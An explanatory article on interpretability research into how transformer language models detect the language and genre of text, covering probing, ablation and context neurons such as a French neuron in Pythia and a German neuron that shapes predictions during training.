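# How language models internally represent the language and genre of their input

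## What a model gains from recognising the kind of text

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the start of a French recipe or some code in Go (a programming language), it writes more of the same, without anyone telling it which kind of text it has. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained models compute internally, look for where the numbers inside the model differ between French and Go, or between a patent and a poem. They know a good deal about how models represent languages, but much less about how they represent genres.

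### The parts of a transformer

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. In an example from *Context Collapse* (2026), "un", "der" and "stand" are separate tokens. "Der" is also a German article, so a token on its own may not show which language the text is in. For each position in the text, the model outputs the probability of every token in its vocabulary coming next. To write, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

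Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and all the numbers the model computes along the way are called activations.

The layers alternate between two kinds. Attention layers move information between positions. They compute how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and bring over a weighted blend of what those positions hold. Without attention, the computation at token 200 would have no access to the 199 earlier tokens that mark the text as German. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, work on each position separately. They multiply the vector by one matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number,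 and multiply by a second matrix to get the vector they add to the stream. Each number between the two matrices corresponds to one unit, called a neuron. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, the layers only add to the stream, so researchers can split a prediction into the contributions of individual parts.

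In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as "this is French", and call a neuron monosemantic if it is active for exactly one feature. Some neurons are close to monosemantic, including one that is active on French text, but many others respond to a mix of unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so it gives them overlapping directions, which causes some interference between them.

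### Why next-token prediction rewards finding the source

During training, the loss at each position in a text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that this training objective alone forces a model to adapt to what it is reading. Training text comes from many sources with different statistics, while a single document usually comes from one. A model that predicted the average continuation for every document would therefore have a higher loss than a model that first narrowed down the source. They describe a natural order of narrowing, from language to genre to author to attitude, and their argument holds for any architecture, including those other than transformers.

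The best possible prediction is then a weighted average over sources:

p(next | context) = Σₛ p(s | context) × p(next | context, s)

Here s ranges over the possible sources, p(s | context) is the probability of source s given the text so far, and p(next | context, s) is the probability of what comes next if s is the right source. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied this formula to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assumed that each training document has a hidden "concept" that shapes all of it, and proved that, under certain conditions, a model fitted to such documents will infer the concept that the examples in a prompt share. The hidden variable can be something other than a subject or a task, such as style, which *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) lists as one possibility.

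An invented example shows how quickly the weights can move. Suppose that German starts at 5% and English at 95%, and that each token of a new document is ten times as likely in German as in English, given the tokens before it. The odds of German start at 1 to 19 and grow tenfold with each token, so its probability rises from 5% to about 34% after one token, 84% after two and 98% after three.

Suppose the latest token is "die". In German it is an article, so a noun is likely to follow, as in "die Frau" (the woman). In English it is a verb or the singular of "dice", and "in", "of" or a full stop could easily follow. Suppose also that "Frau" has a probability of 2% here in German and almost zero in English. A model that weights the two predictions by the probability of each language gives "Frau" 0.1% if German has a probability of 5%, and almost the full 2% if German has a probability of 98%.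 If "Frau" comes next, the loss is about 10 bits in the first case and 5.7 in the second. Early language models predicted each token from only the few before it, and one that used only the previous token would have had to average the two languages at every "die".

Some sources take longer than three tokens to identify. Riechers and colleagues distinguish cases by how the sources differ. If one source uses symbols that the other never does, a single token can be enough to tell them apart, as when a Cyrillic letter rules out a purely Latin text. If both use the same symbols but some sequences occur in only one of them, the model can tell them apart once such a sequence appears. If the sources differ only in how often symbols or sequences occur, certainty grows gradually. Formal and slightly less formal prose probably differ in roughly this way. Riechers and colleagues worked this case out for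 coins of many different biases, where the remaining excess uncertainty halves each time the number of observed tosses doubles.

The formula describes ideal prediction, and the evidence is mixed on whether real models compute anything like it. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers on unlabelled sequences from three families of artificial source, mixed in equal parts, and compared them with a predictor that knew the families and applied the formula exactly. After four tokens, their four-layer models came within 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits of this predictor in two runs. In a separate test, they changed the rules of a source after 256 tokens, which never happened in training. At token 1,024 the transformer still lost 0.35 bits per token more than it did on unchanged sequences, almost exactly what the ideal predictor's slow adaptation implies. Web pages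 do mix languages, so a model trained on them may adapt faster. But two systems can make the same predictions by different methods, and Feder and Urbanke write that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation".

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write about 400,000 short documents while he nudged its activations in one of eight hidden ways, switching between them at random times. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on these documents. A simple linear readout of the new model's activations identified the current nudge at 58% of tokens, where chance is 12.5% and an observer with full knowledge of the process reaches 76%. A model trained on fairly natural text therefore keeps a running estimate of a hidden source, at least when the source is this artificial. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context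 Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found evidence against a Bayesian account. A strict Bayesian's forecasts must not drift on average as it imagines further data, but the large models they tested broke that rule in three experiments. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data as the theory requires. The safest reading is that the formula explains why recognising the source helps, but leaves open how a model does it.

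### Language, script, genre and register

"Kind of text" covers several properties that vary independently, including language and script. Script is the writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari. For example, Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin, and hundreds of languages use the Latin script.

Within a language, *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes dialect, which depends on who is writing, from register, which depends on the situation they are writing in. Scottish English is a dialect, and the language of a job application is a register. The paper uses "variety" as a neutral term for any of these, which avoids deciding whether Scots is a dialect or a language. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) also distinguishes register from style. Style is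 the habit of a person or group, whereas the features of a register are used because they suit the occasion.

Genre is the kind of document, such as a news report, a patent or a poem. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina, 2024) defines it by the text's function, the author's purpose and the form. Scholars disagree on where genre stops and register begins, and some use the words interchangeably. It still helps to use "genre" for the kind of document and "register" for how formal or slangy the writing is, since a review can be formal or slangy.

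Topic is easily mistaken for genre because the two go together in almost any collection of texts. Patents mention machines, for example, and recipes mention butter. Roussinov and colleagues measured how far this misleads language models by giving each model five labelled examples and asking it to sort new texts into two genres. Guessing would get 50% right. GPT-4o got 90.4% when the examples shared a topic with the test texts, and 68.8% when they did not. Detailed instructions to ignore topic and attend to things like tone, purpose and sentence structure raised the lower score only to 76%. Newer models may well do better, but topic and genre will still go together in the texts. Genre is also hard to identify from short samples. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), the majority vote of human readers matched the recorded genre for only about 68% of single sentences.

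A direction that separates a model's activations on patents from its activations on recipes may reflect the difference in topic, machinery versus food, rather than the difference in genre. Researchers studying language can avoid this problem by using translations, which keep the content fixed while the language changes. Texts that present the same content in different genres are scarcer, which is one reason there is less research on how models represent genre.

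### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. If the probe can distinguish German from English in new texts, the activations contain that distinction in a form the probe can use. It is less certain exactly what the probe has detected. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe using activations averaged over whole French passages cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to French nouns from one that responds to French verbs.

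A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where x is the original vector, x̂ the rebuilt one and a the list of feature strengths, so it learns to rebuild x closely while leaving most features at zero. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the vector has dimensions, which makes room to represent features in superposition separately.

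Ablation removes something. Researchers set a neuron or feature to zero, or to its average value, and measure how the predictions change.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher might run the model on a German sentence and its English translation, then replace some activations in the English run with those from the German run. If German words become likely, the copied activations carried information that affects the output language.

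Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, to push its output in some direction. Jerpelea's nudges steered the model this way, using directions from a sparse autoencoder. He applied each nudge at every layer from 12 to 23 because later layers could undo a push made at only one layer.

### Present, used, reported

Three questions about a property such as "this text is German" are easy to confuse: whether the activations contain the information, whether the model uses it to predict, and whether the model can report it when asked.

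Probes, sparse autoencoders and counts of which units are active on which languages, such as the LAPE score, test whether information is present in a model. Failing to find it is weak evidence that it is absent, because the result depends on the method. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) tried to read the model's eventual next token from its early layers. Applying the model's own output step directly to those layers recovered almost nothing, but a readout trained for the purpose ranked the right token first at roughly 20% of positions from the first layer on.

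A probe can detect information that no later layer uses, so Zhang and colleagues recommend following probes with interventions. The main interventions, ablation and patching, can also mislead. If two neurons carry the same information, removing one may change little, and an edited activation may take a value that never occurs when the model runs normally. Steering is weaker evidence of use. It shows that altering a direction can change the output, but the model may still hardly rely on that direction when it processes ordinary text.

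To test whether a model can report the language or genre of its input, researchers can ask it and check the answer. A model might continue Norwegian text flawlessly and still call it Danish. Even a correct answer does not show that the model drew on the same features that guide its predictions. To find that out, researchers have to edit those features and ask again.

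## Neurons that detect French, Go code or patents

A token such as "die" fits both German and English, so attention must bring in evidence from other tokens before a neuron can detect German. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) worked out how this happens in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model.

### How attention gathers the evidence

An attention layer has several heads, each computing its own relevance weights over the earlier tokens. The first layer of GPT-2 Small has twelve. Three attend mainly to the last five tokens, which helps join fragments into words, and two attend almost entirely to earlier copies of the current token. Six others spread their attention widely. According to *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT 2*, an earlier post on the same heads, their weights fade roughly exponentially over about 50 tokens.

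Gibson set out to replace these six heads with a sum simple enough to read off from the model's weights. A head computes a score for each token, and softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total. If each score is a part that depends on the token's position plus a part that depends on which token it is, the exponential turns that sum into a product:

attention(i) = pos(i) × content(xᵢ) / [Σⱼ pos(j) × content(xⱼ)]

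Here pos(i) is the weight that position i would get if every token in the text were the same, and content(xᵢ) depends on the token xᵢ. The split is only approximate, because GPT-2 rescales each vector before attention in a way that mixes position with content. Gibson approximated the rescaling and found that the resulting weights typically misplaced only about 5% of a head's attention.

The denominator is a bigger obstacle because it depends on every token in the text, which can make the influence of "favour" depend on all its neighbours. For a head that attends broadly, though, the denominator is stable because it averages over many tokens. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, the denominator's variance would be Σ pos(j)² times the variance of content(x). A head that spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens has Σ pos(j)² = 1/50, so the variance is a fiftieth of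 what it would be for a head that attends to one token. The variance of content(x) is also small if the head depends only weakly on content. Real tokens are not independent, but Gibson measured the denominators on 1,000 web texts and found that each head's values clustered around a central one. The clusters were loosest for the heads most sensitive to stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").

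Gibson therefore measured each head's denominator on a single "calibration text" and treated it as a constant from then on. He also gave all six heads the same positional pattern, since theirs were similar, and fixed the current token as "the" in the middle of the model's context window. What a head copies from each token is nearly a fixed function of that token too, because no earlier layer has changed its vector yet. The six heads' combined input to neuron j then becomes

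input to neuron j ≈ Σᵢ pos(i) × cⱼ(xᵢ)

where cⱼ(xᵢ) is a fixed score for each pair of neuron and vocabulary token. The sum is a weighted average of these scores, with recent tokens counting most. The neuron's other inputs and a constant bias are added to it, and the nonlinear function keeps the activation near zero unless the total is high enough.

Word order affects the sum only through how recent each token is, so shuffling the last ten words of a French sentence would hardly change it. These heads detect French, British spelling and Java code by their characteristic mixes of tokens.

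### A neuron for Commonwealth English

To see what a neuron detects, a researcher can sort the vocabulary by how much each token raises or lowers the neuron's input. For one neuron, the tokens that raise the input most include "favour", "whilst", "isation", "£" and "BBC", and those that lower it most include "favor", "gotten", "izations", "GOP" and "Texas". Gibson describes this neuron as separating Commonwealth from American English. Spelling, vocabulary and place names all affect the input, so an American article about the BBC in Manchester would also raise it.

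*Positional kernels of attention heads*, a shorter account of the same work, compares this to Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence:

log odds of British = log prior odds + Σᵢ log [p(xᵢ | British) / p(xᵢ | American)]

In the earlier example of German, each token multiplied the odds by ten, which adds the same amount to the log odds each time. The neuron's token scores resemble the log ratios, and its bias resembles the prior. But the neuron receives an average, so 500 British tokens push it hardly higher than 100 do, whereas the log odds would keep growing. Averaging also means the neuron can respond soon after a text switches from one variety to another. The average is compressed, since GPT-2 Small has only 768 numbers per position to summarise a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

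Gibson computed the scores for all 3,072 neurons in the first layer and kept the roughly 100 whose 20th-largest score exceeded 5. Most seem to detect topics, such as astronomy, cryptocurrency or American football. Several respond to program code, one to informal words such as "kinda" and "anyway", and one to old-fashioned prose with words like "unto" and "thereby". Gibson had the language model DeepSeek-R1 label the neurons from their top tokens, so some labels may be imprecise. The Commonwealth neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so the method can predict a neuron's response to a kind of text absent from the calibration.

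To check the approximation, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 random web texts and compared the real inputs with the predicted ones. The median correlation across the selected neurons was 0.95, with 14% of the variance unexplained. The fit is worse for texts with an unusual share of stop words. For example, the sum consistently underestimates the Bible's effect on a neuron that detects religious text. The approximation is accurate enough to show what a neuron detects, but less reliable for predicting its exact activation at a given token.

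None of this shows how the neuron affects the model's predictions. The earlier post notes that GPT-2 Small has two neurons for British text, numbers 300 and 704, which add to the residual stream in opposite directions and may partly cancel each other out. If they do, their combined effect could be small even if each neuron detects British text very well.

The method also depends on GPT-2 adding a position vector to each token's vector. Many later models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate a head's vectors by an angle that depends on position. A head in such a model can favour one token over another at some positions but not at others, so the split into pos and content may fail. The earlier post argues that rotary models can still have broad averaging heads, but nobody has yet shown this with a comparable token-by-token sum for a French neuron in a rotary model.

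### Searching with sparse probes

Two years before Gibson's paper, Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons by starting from labelled text. They called them context neurons because they are active on most tokens of one kind of text. Their method, k-sparse probing, trains a linear classifier on at most k neurons from a layer. An ordinary probe can combine thousands of neurons, so it can succeed even if each is nearly useless alone. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron and succeeds only if that neuron alone separates French from everything else.

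The hard part is choosing the neurons, since a layer with thousands of them has an enormous number of possible subsets. Gurnee and colleagues first ranked neurons by a simple score:

sⱼ = (mean activation of neuron j on French) − (mean activation of neuron j on other text)

They kept the top candidates and tried several ways of choosing among them. They graded the probes by F1, which combines precision (for a French probe, the share of texts it labels French that are French) with recall (the share of French texts it finds). The simple score did about as well as much slower methods. Probes using the neurons it chose had an average F1 of 0.83 with one neuron and 0.89 with eight, across all the models and more than 100 features, compared with 0.57 for one random neuron.

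Labels for language, code and document source apply to a whole sequence of up to 512 tokens, but a neuron that detects French may be inactive on some of those tokens, perhaps numbers or punctuation. A probe trained on randomly chosen tokens could miss it, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the sequence and trained the probe on the averages. They then recorded the selected neurons' activations token by token, because the averages are ambiguous.

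They used three collections of text, each with nine classes:

| Collection | Classes | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Europarl, proceedings of the European Parliament | Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish | 28,084 |
| Source files from GitHub | C, C++, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, XML | 5,397 |
| The Pile, a large collection of training text | US patents, court opinions, Wikipedia, medical abstracts, scientific papers, Enron emails, GitHub, Stack Exchange, Hacker News | 8,413 |

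Each collection has a weakness. All the Europarl texts are parliamentary, so Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe might detect a style or topic instead of the language. Code files also contain plain English. The researchers left out the first 50 tokens of each file, which often contain a licence notice, but the probes still did worst on HTML and XML, which have a lot of ordinary text between the tags. In the Pile, as in most collections, topic and genre are correlated.

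The models were seven members of the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons in six layers. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons in 32 layers.

### French, Go and patents

The probes identified single neurons that were active almost exclusively on French, on Go code or on US Patent Office documents, and 21 more for other languages and sources. The Go neuron, number 3108 in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model, depends most clearly on context. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but the neuron is active on it only in Go. Because the token is the same in each language, the difference has to come from the surrounding text.

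Pythia's attention and feed-forward layers read the same vector in parallel, so the first feed-forward layer receives information only about the current token. Context neurons can appear from the second layer on, and Gurnee and colleagues found them mostly in the middle layers. Neurons there can use what earlier layers have computed, including word order, so the French neuron may rely on more than the mix of tokens in the text.

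A model has far more features than neurons, so it is less obvious why it would give a whole neuron to French. Gurnee and colleagues compared context features with two-word phrases such as "social security", which early layers represent with several neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases. Phrases can share neurons with little interference because only one phrase can end at any given token. If three neurons are all strongly active, "social security" may be the only phrase that fits. But French occurs together with nearly every other feature of a French text, including its topic, tone and grammar. If French shared a neuron with one of these, the neuron would often receive both signals at once, and they would be hard for later layers to separate. French also affects the prediction of almost every token, so a separate neuron may be justified. This explanation is plausible, and toy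 models support parts of it, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test it directly on language.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) examined neuron activations for 11 programming languages and English. Neurons specific to a language were concentrated in the lowest layers, while those exclusive to a single programming language tended to be near the top. The researchers could not identify specific neurons for programming languages whose representations closely matched those of several others. The Go neuron may therefore be clean partly because Go is distinctive.

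### What a model loses without the neuron

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the models' predictions depend on these context neurons by setting individual neurons to zero for every token and measuring the loss on each kind of text. The loss rose clearly on the kind of text the neuron detects and hardly changed on the others, which is evidence that the models use these neurons.

Removing one neuron raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. If the original loss were 4 bits per token in both models, the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 20% in the smaller model and about 0.5% in the larger one.

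But the two figures may not be a fair comparison. Gurnee and colleagues do not say which kind of text the 0.2% refers to, and the context neurons they show from the largest model detect document sources such as patents. A patent neuron might matter less than a French one in a model of any size, since patents are still written in English. The number of neurons also grows 43-fold between the two models, while the effect shrinks 40-fold. That may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that each neuron contributes a smaller share of the computation in a larger model.

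If the fall is real, one explanation is redundancy. A larger model may have several neurons that carry the same information, or its later layers may detect the language again from the tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for neurons that track facts about people, such as their occupation. Removing one of these neurons had little effect on the model's answers.

Alternatively, the feature may split into several. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online. French could split similarly, for instance into formal French and French dialogue. Removing one of these neurons might then make the model much worse at predicting one kind of French text but barely change its average performance on all French.

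The signal could also be spread over many neurons that each contribute a little. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right form. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed almost all of that preference. They did not test French or Go, but if a choice between singular and plural takes a couple of hundred neurons in a model of this size, it would be surprising if one neuron carried most of the information about language.

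Removing neurons in groups would help to distinguish these explanations, which removing one neuron at a time can't do. If the neurons are redundant copies, the loss should stay low until few copies remain and then rise sharply. If the feature is split between neurons, each removal should mainly raise the loss on one sort of French. If the signal is spread across many neurons, the loss should climb steadily as more are removed.

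Gurnee and colleagues found that probes for programming languages needed fewer neurons as models grew, so information about the language became more concentrated in individual neurons. Larger models therefore do not necessarily have worse detectors. A larger model could have a neuron that detects Go more selectively than a smaller model's does and still depend on it less.

### Whether a French neuron responds only to French

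Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are monosemantic, but they report exceptions. The French neuron is active on French names in non-French text and on other tokens strongly linked to France. Many of the code neurons are inactive on comments in code files.

Other exceptions may well have gone unnoticed, because the usual checks can miss rare ones. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but fewer than half of its activations in raw text were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Headings are so rare among randomly chosen tokens that they had barely affected the score. A probe for the names of ice hockey players led to a neuron that seems to detect Canada.

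Looking only at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly can also mislead. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 examples might have called it a German neuron. To prove that a neuron responds only to French, researchers would need to define French exactly and search billions of tokens for anything else that activates the neuron.

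Some of the known exceptions make sense if the neuron's function is to help predict the next token. A comment in a Go file is usually in English, so treating it as Go would make the predictions worse. A French name in an English article makes another French word slightly more likely, as in the title of a book or the name of a street. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may represent features like French by degree, related to the probability that the text is French, because the evidence arrives in many small pieces. If so, moderate activation on a French name would reflect weak evidence of French. Researchers could test this by checking whether the neuron's activation tracks the probability of French at each token, including in texts that mix two languages.

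## How a German neuron changes predictions

Detecting German helps a model only if the detection changes which tokens it predicts. In early work, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, traced one German neuron's effect on the output of Pythia 70M, a very small model. The model's size made it practical to examine every neuron at many points in training, but larger models may work differently.

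The neuron, L3N669, is number 669 in layer 3. Quirke and colleagues recorded 10,000 of its activations on German text and 10,000 on English, all from the European Parliament. They fitted a threshold to 16,000 of these values and tested it on the other 4,000, where it separated the two languages with an F1 of 0.97. Labelling everything German would give an F1 of 0.67 on such balanced data, so 0.97 is a strong result. But the test compared German only with English, so it doesn't rule out that the neuron is also active on Dutch or Swedish.

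### Pinning the neuron to English

Gurnee and colleagues had tested context neurons by setting their activations to zero. This can be a poor choice because a neuron may have a small, steady activation on all text that later layers depend on. Quirke and colleagues instead fixed L3N669 at its average activation on English text, which removes the neuron's evidence of German but keeps the steady activation. Other neurons can still carry evidence that the text is German.

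Pinning the neuron raised the fully trained model's loss on German text by over 10%. If the original loss were 4 bits per token, a 10% increase would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about a quarter. This increase in loss is large for one neuron out of 12,288, and similar to the 8% that Gurnee and colleagues measured for French in the same model.

When the neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The vector can affect the output directly, because it stays in the stream until the end, where it raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. It can also affect the output indirectly, because later layers take it as input, which changes what they add to the stream.

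To measure the direct effect, Quirke and colleagues ran the model normally on German text and saved the activations of every later layer. They then ran it again with L3N669 pinned, but replaced the later layers' activations with the saved ones. Because the later layers contributed the same as before, any rise in loss came from the neuron's own vector.

To measure the indirect effect, they reversed the procedure. In the first run, they pinned the neuron to its English value and saved the resulting later activations. In the second run, they left the neuron alone but inserted the saved activations. The neuron therefore added its usual German vector, while the later layers contributed what they would have if the neuron had been at its English value.

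Write L(a, b) for the loss when the neuron's own vector reflects activation a and the later layers respond to activation b. If g is the neuron's normal activation on German and e its English average, then

direct effect = L(e, g) − L(g, g)

indirect effect = L(g, e) − L(g, g)

total effect = L(e, e) − L(g, g)

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, because softmax is not linear. If either route is enough to make the right token likely, blocking one harms the prediction only a little, while blocking both harms it a lot. On ordinary German text, L3N669 had large direct and indirect effects.

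### The direct effect: more common German tokens

The direct effect is easier to inspect because it depends only on the model's weights. Each vocabulary token has a vector that the model uses to compute that token's final score. Apart from a final rescaling, one unit of the neuron's activation changes the score by the dot product of this vector and the neuron's output vector. Quirke and colleagues took the 200 most frequent tokens in each language's parliamentary text and removed numbers, punctuation, and tokens common in both languages, which left 188 for each language.

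L3N669 strongly raises the scores of German tokens and leaves those of English tokens almost unchanged. English tokens still become less likely, because softmax makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose common German tokens have a combined probability of 20% and the neuron adds 1 to each of their scores. Their combined odds grow by a factor of about 2.7, which raises their probability to about 40%, and every other token becomes about a quarter less likely.

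This is a crude adjustment. It makes "und" and "nicht" more likely everywhere in a German text, whatever the previous word was.

### The indirect effect: completing German sequences

The later layers make more specific predictions. Quirke and colleagues found that these layers complete certain three-token sequences common in German, but only when L3N669 is active. The researchers call these sequences contextual n-grams. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens.

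To give an invented example, a tokeniser built mainly for English might split "Vorschlag" (proposal), a common word in parliamentary German, into "Vor", "sch" and "lag". To test such a sequence in isolation, Quirke and colleagues put 20 tokens in front of it, drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens. The input would then be a jumble like "der nicht und wir für", followed by "Vor", "sch" and "lag". The jumble is recognisably German but has no grammar or topic to help the model.

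When the model reaches "sch", L3N669 is active, and attention has brought over the information that the previous token was "Vor". A later neuron might receive an input of 1 from each of "Vor", "sch" and L3N669, and become active only when the total exceeds 2.5. The total is 3, so the neuron becomes active and raises the score of "lag". If L3N669 is instead fixed at the near-zero value it has on English text, the total is only about 2, so the later neuron stays inactive and doesn't raise the score of "lag", even though "Vor" and "sch" are still there.

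The two measurements give clearly different results in this example. The run for the direct effect restores the later neuron's saved activation, so "lag" keeps its boost and the loss hardly changes. In the run for the indirect effect, the boost disappears even though L3N669 still adds its German vector to the stream. The real model is more complicated because several neurons contribute to each sequence and none of them represents only one sequence.

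Quirke and colleagues collected 189 real sequences that behave like this. In the fully trained model, pinning L3N669 more than doubled the loss on them, mostly through the indirect route. This is partly a result of how they chose the sequences, because they had searched for ones that the model predicted well, that became much harder to predict without the neuron, and for which the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. The 189 sequences show that the mechanism exists, but not how many German sequences depend on it. Quirke and colleagues also leave open whether L3N669 contributes to other circuits (groups of connected components that carry out a computation together).

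### The detector came first

EleutherAI saved copies of the Pythia models, called checkpoints, throughout training. It saved them most often at the start, so checkpoint 10 comes very early. Around that point the model's loss fell sharply on English, German and nearly all of the 189 sequences.

Many German detectors appeared at the same time. Quirke and colleagues counted 229 neurons, almost 2% of the model's total, that separated German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most lost this ability between checkpoints 10 and 15. L3N669 was an exception, reaching an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and improving until checkpoint 30.

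The model came to depend on L3N669 long after the neuron began detecting German. Pinning the neuron raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, compared with over 10% at checkpoint 100. The 189 sequences showed the same delay. The model could predict them soon after checkpoint 10, but until about checkpoint 30 it did so almost equally well with the neuron pinned. At checkpoint 20, a probe would have shown that the neuron detected German very well, but not that the model barely relied on it.

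Most of the 229 neurons made no noticeable difference when Quirke and colleagues pinned them one at a time. The model may not have used them, or other detectors may have compensated for the pinned one. Quirke and colleagues compare these neurons to neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class of image early in training and later stop doing so.

The timing of the sudden improvement may depend partly on how Pythia was trained, since it coincided with the warm-up, a period at the start of training when the size of the weight updates grew steadily. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes versions of Pythia 14M and 70M with a warm-up extended to 14,300 steps. If the warm-up determines when German neurons appear, they should appear later in those models.

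How suddenly the neuron itself formed is also debatable. A workshop abstract titled *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* describes the formation as gradual, whereas the full paper of the same title places most of it in the rapid change around checkpoint 10. The F1 scores fit either description, since they rose quickly to 0.9 and then more slowly to 0.97.

### Why depend on the neuron at all?

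The model could already predict the German sequences without L3N669, and its loss on them improved only marginally as it came to depend more on the neuron. This fits poorly with the idea that models acquire abilities in sudden steps that each lower the loss. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit because training joined two parts that already existed and worked separately.

They guess that the connection reduces interference. Different sequences often share neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues found for phrases like "social security", so a neuron can become partly active on the wrong text. In the invented example, a neuron that detected "Vor" and "sch" without checking for German might have a threshold of 1.5. An English text with "sch" in a surname would supply 1, and 0.6 of stray input from unrelated features would then activate the neuron. With the German input included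 and the threshold at 2.5, the same total of 1.6 would be too low to activate it.

Quirke and colleagues did not test this guess. It would explain why the loss on German sequences stayed flat, since the benefit would come on other text, where the model would wrongly predict German completions less often. Another possible explanation is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is often used in training. It favours spreading a neuron's input over several signals that occur together. "Vor" and "sch" nearly always occur together with German, so weight decay alone might gradually shift some of the input to L3N669.

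One could test this guess by holding L3N669's activation at its average on German text while the model reads English. If the connection suppresses false alarms, the later neurons should activate on more English tokens and raise the scores of German endings that do not belong there. The rise should be larger than L3N669's direct effect alone would produce.

### Language detection during the training of larger models

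Researchers have since followed larger models through training, mostly with probes and counts of selective units. They have not ablated a language detector at successive checkpoints, which is what made the Pythia result informative. Their work is therefore better evidence of when a model contains information about language than of when it starts to use that information.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) studied BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with public checkpoints, in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*. They picked a random token from each of many sentences and trained a linear probe to identify the language from the activations at that position. In the 560-million-parameter model, the probe did well at every layer by training step 1,000. By step 400,000, its accuracy in the first layer had fallen to 57%. At that later step, accuracy rose up to layer 5, declined until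 layer 14, and then recovered to match the step-1,000 checkpoint in the last layers. The 7.1-billion-parameter model also had weaker language information in its middle layers.

In BLOOM, as in Pythia, information about language is in more places early in training than it is later. But Pythia's surplus detectors disappeared within a few checkpoints of forming, while BLOOM's probe accuracy stayed high through step 10,000 and declined mainly after step 100,000. Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that limited capacity leads the model to replace separate representations of "house", "casa" and "Haus" with a shared one, while the last layers keep track of the language to predict the next token.

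A steering experiment supports the first half of that account. Riemenschneider and Frank found the 500 neurons that best indicated a concept, such as "earthquake", in Spanish sentences. They fixed these neurons at their typical values for the concept and had the model write from only a start-of-text marker. At training step 10,000, it wrote mostly in Spanish. At step 400,000, it still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. The early "earthquake" neurons evidently encoded Spanish as well as the concept, while the later ones encoded Spanish much less.

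Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, also found that the number of language-selective neurons falls during training. They ran checkpoints of the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model on Bible verses in several languages and measured how much each neuron contributed, in each language, to the similarity between the model's activations on different verses. They called a neuron "key" to a language if its contribution there was more than two standard deviations above its average across languages. The key neurons that remained later in training were more concentrated in the first layers.

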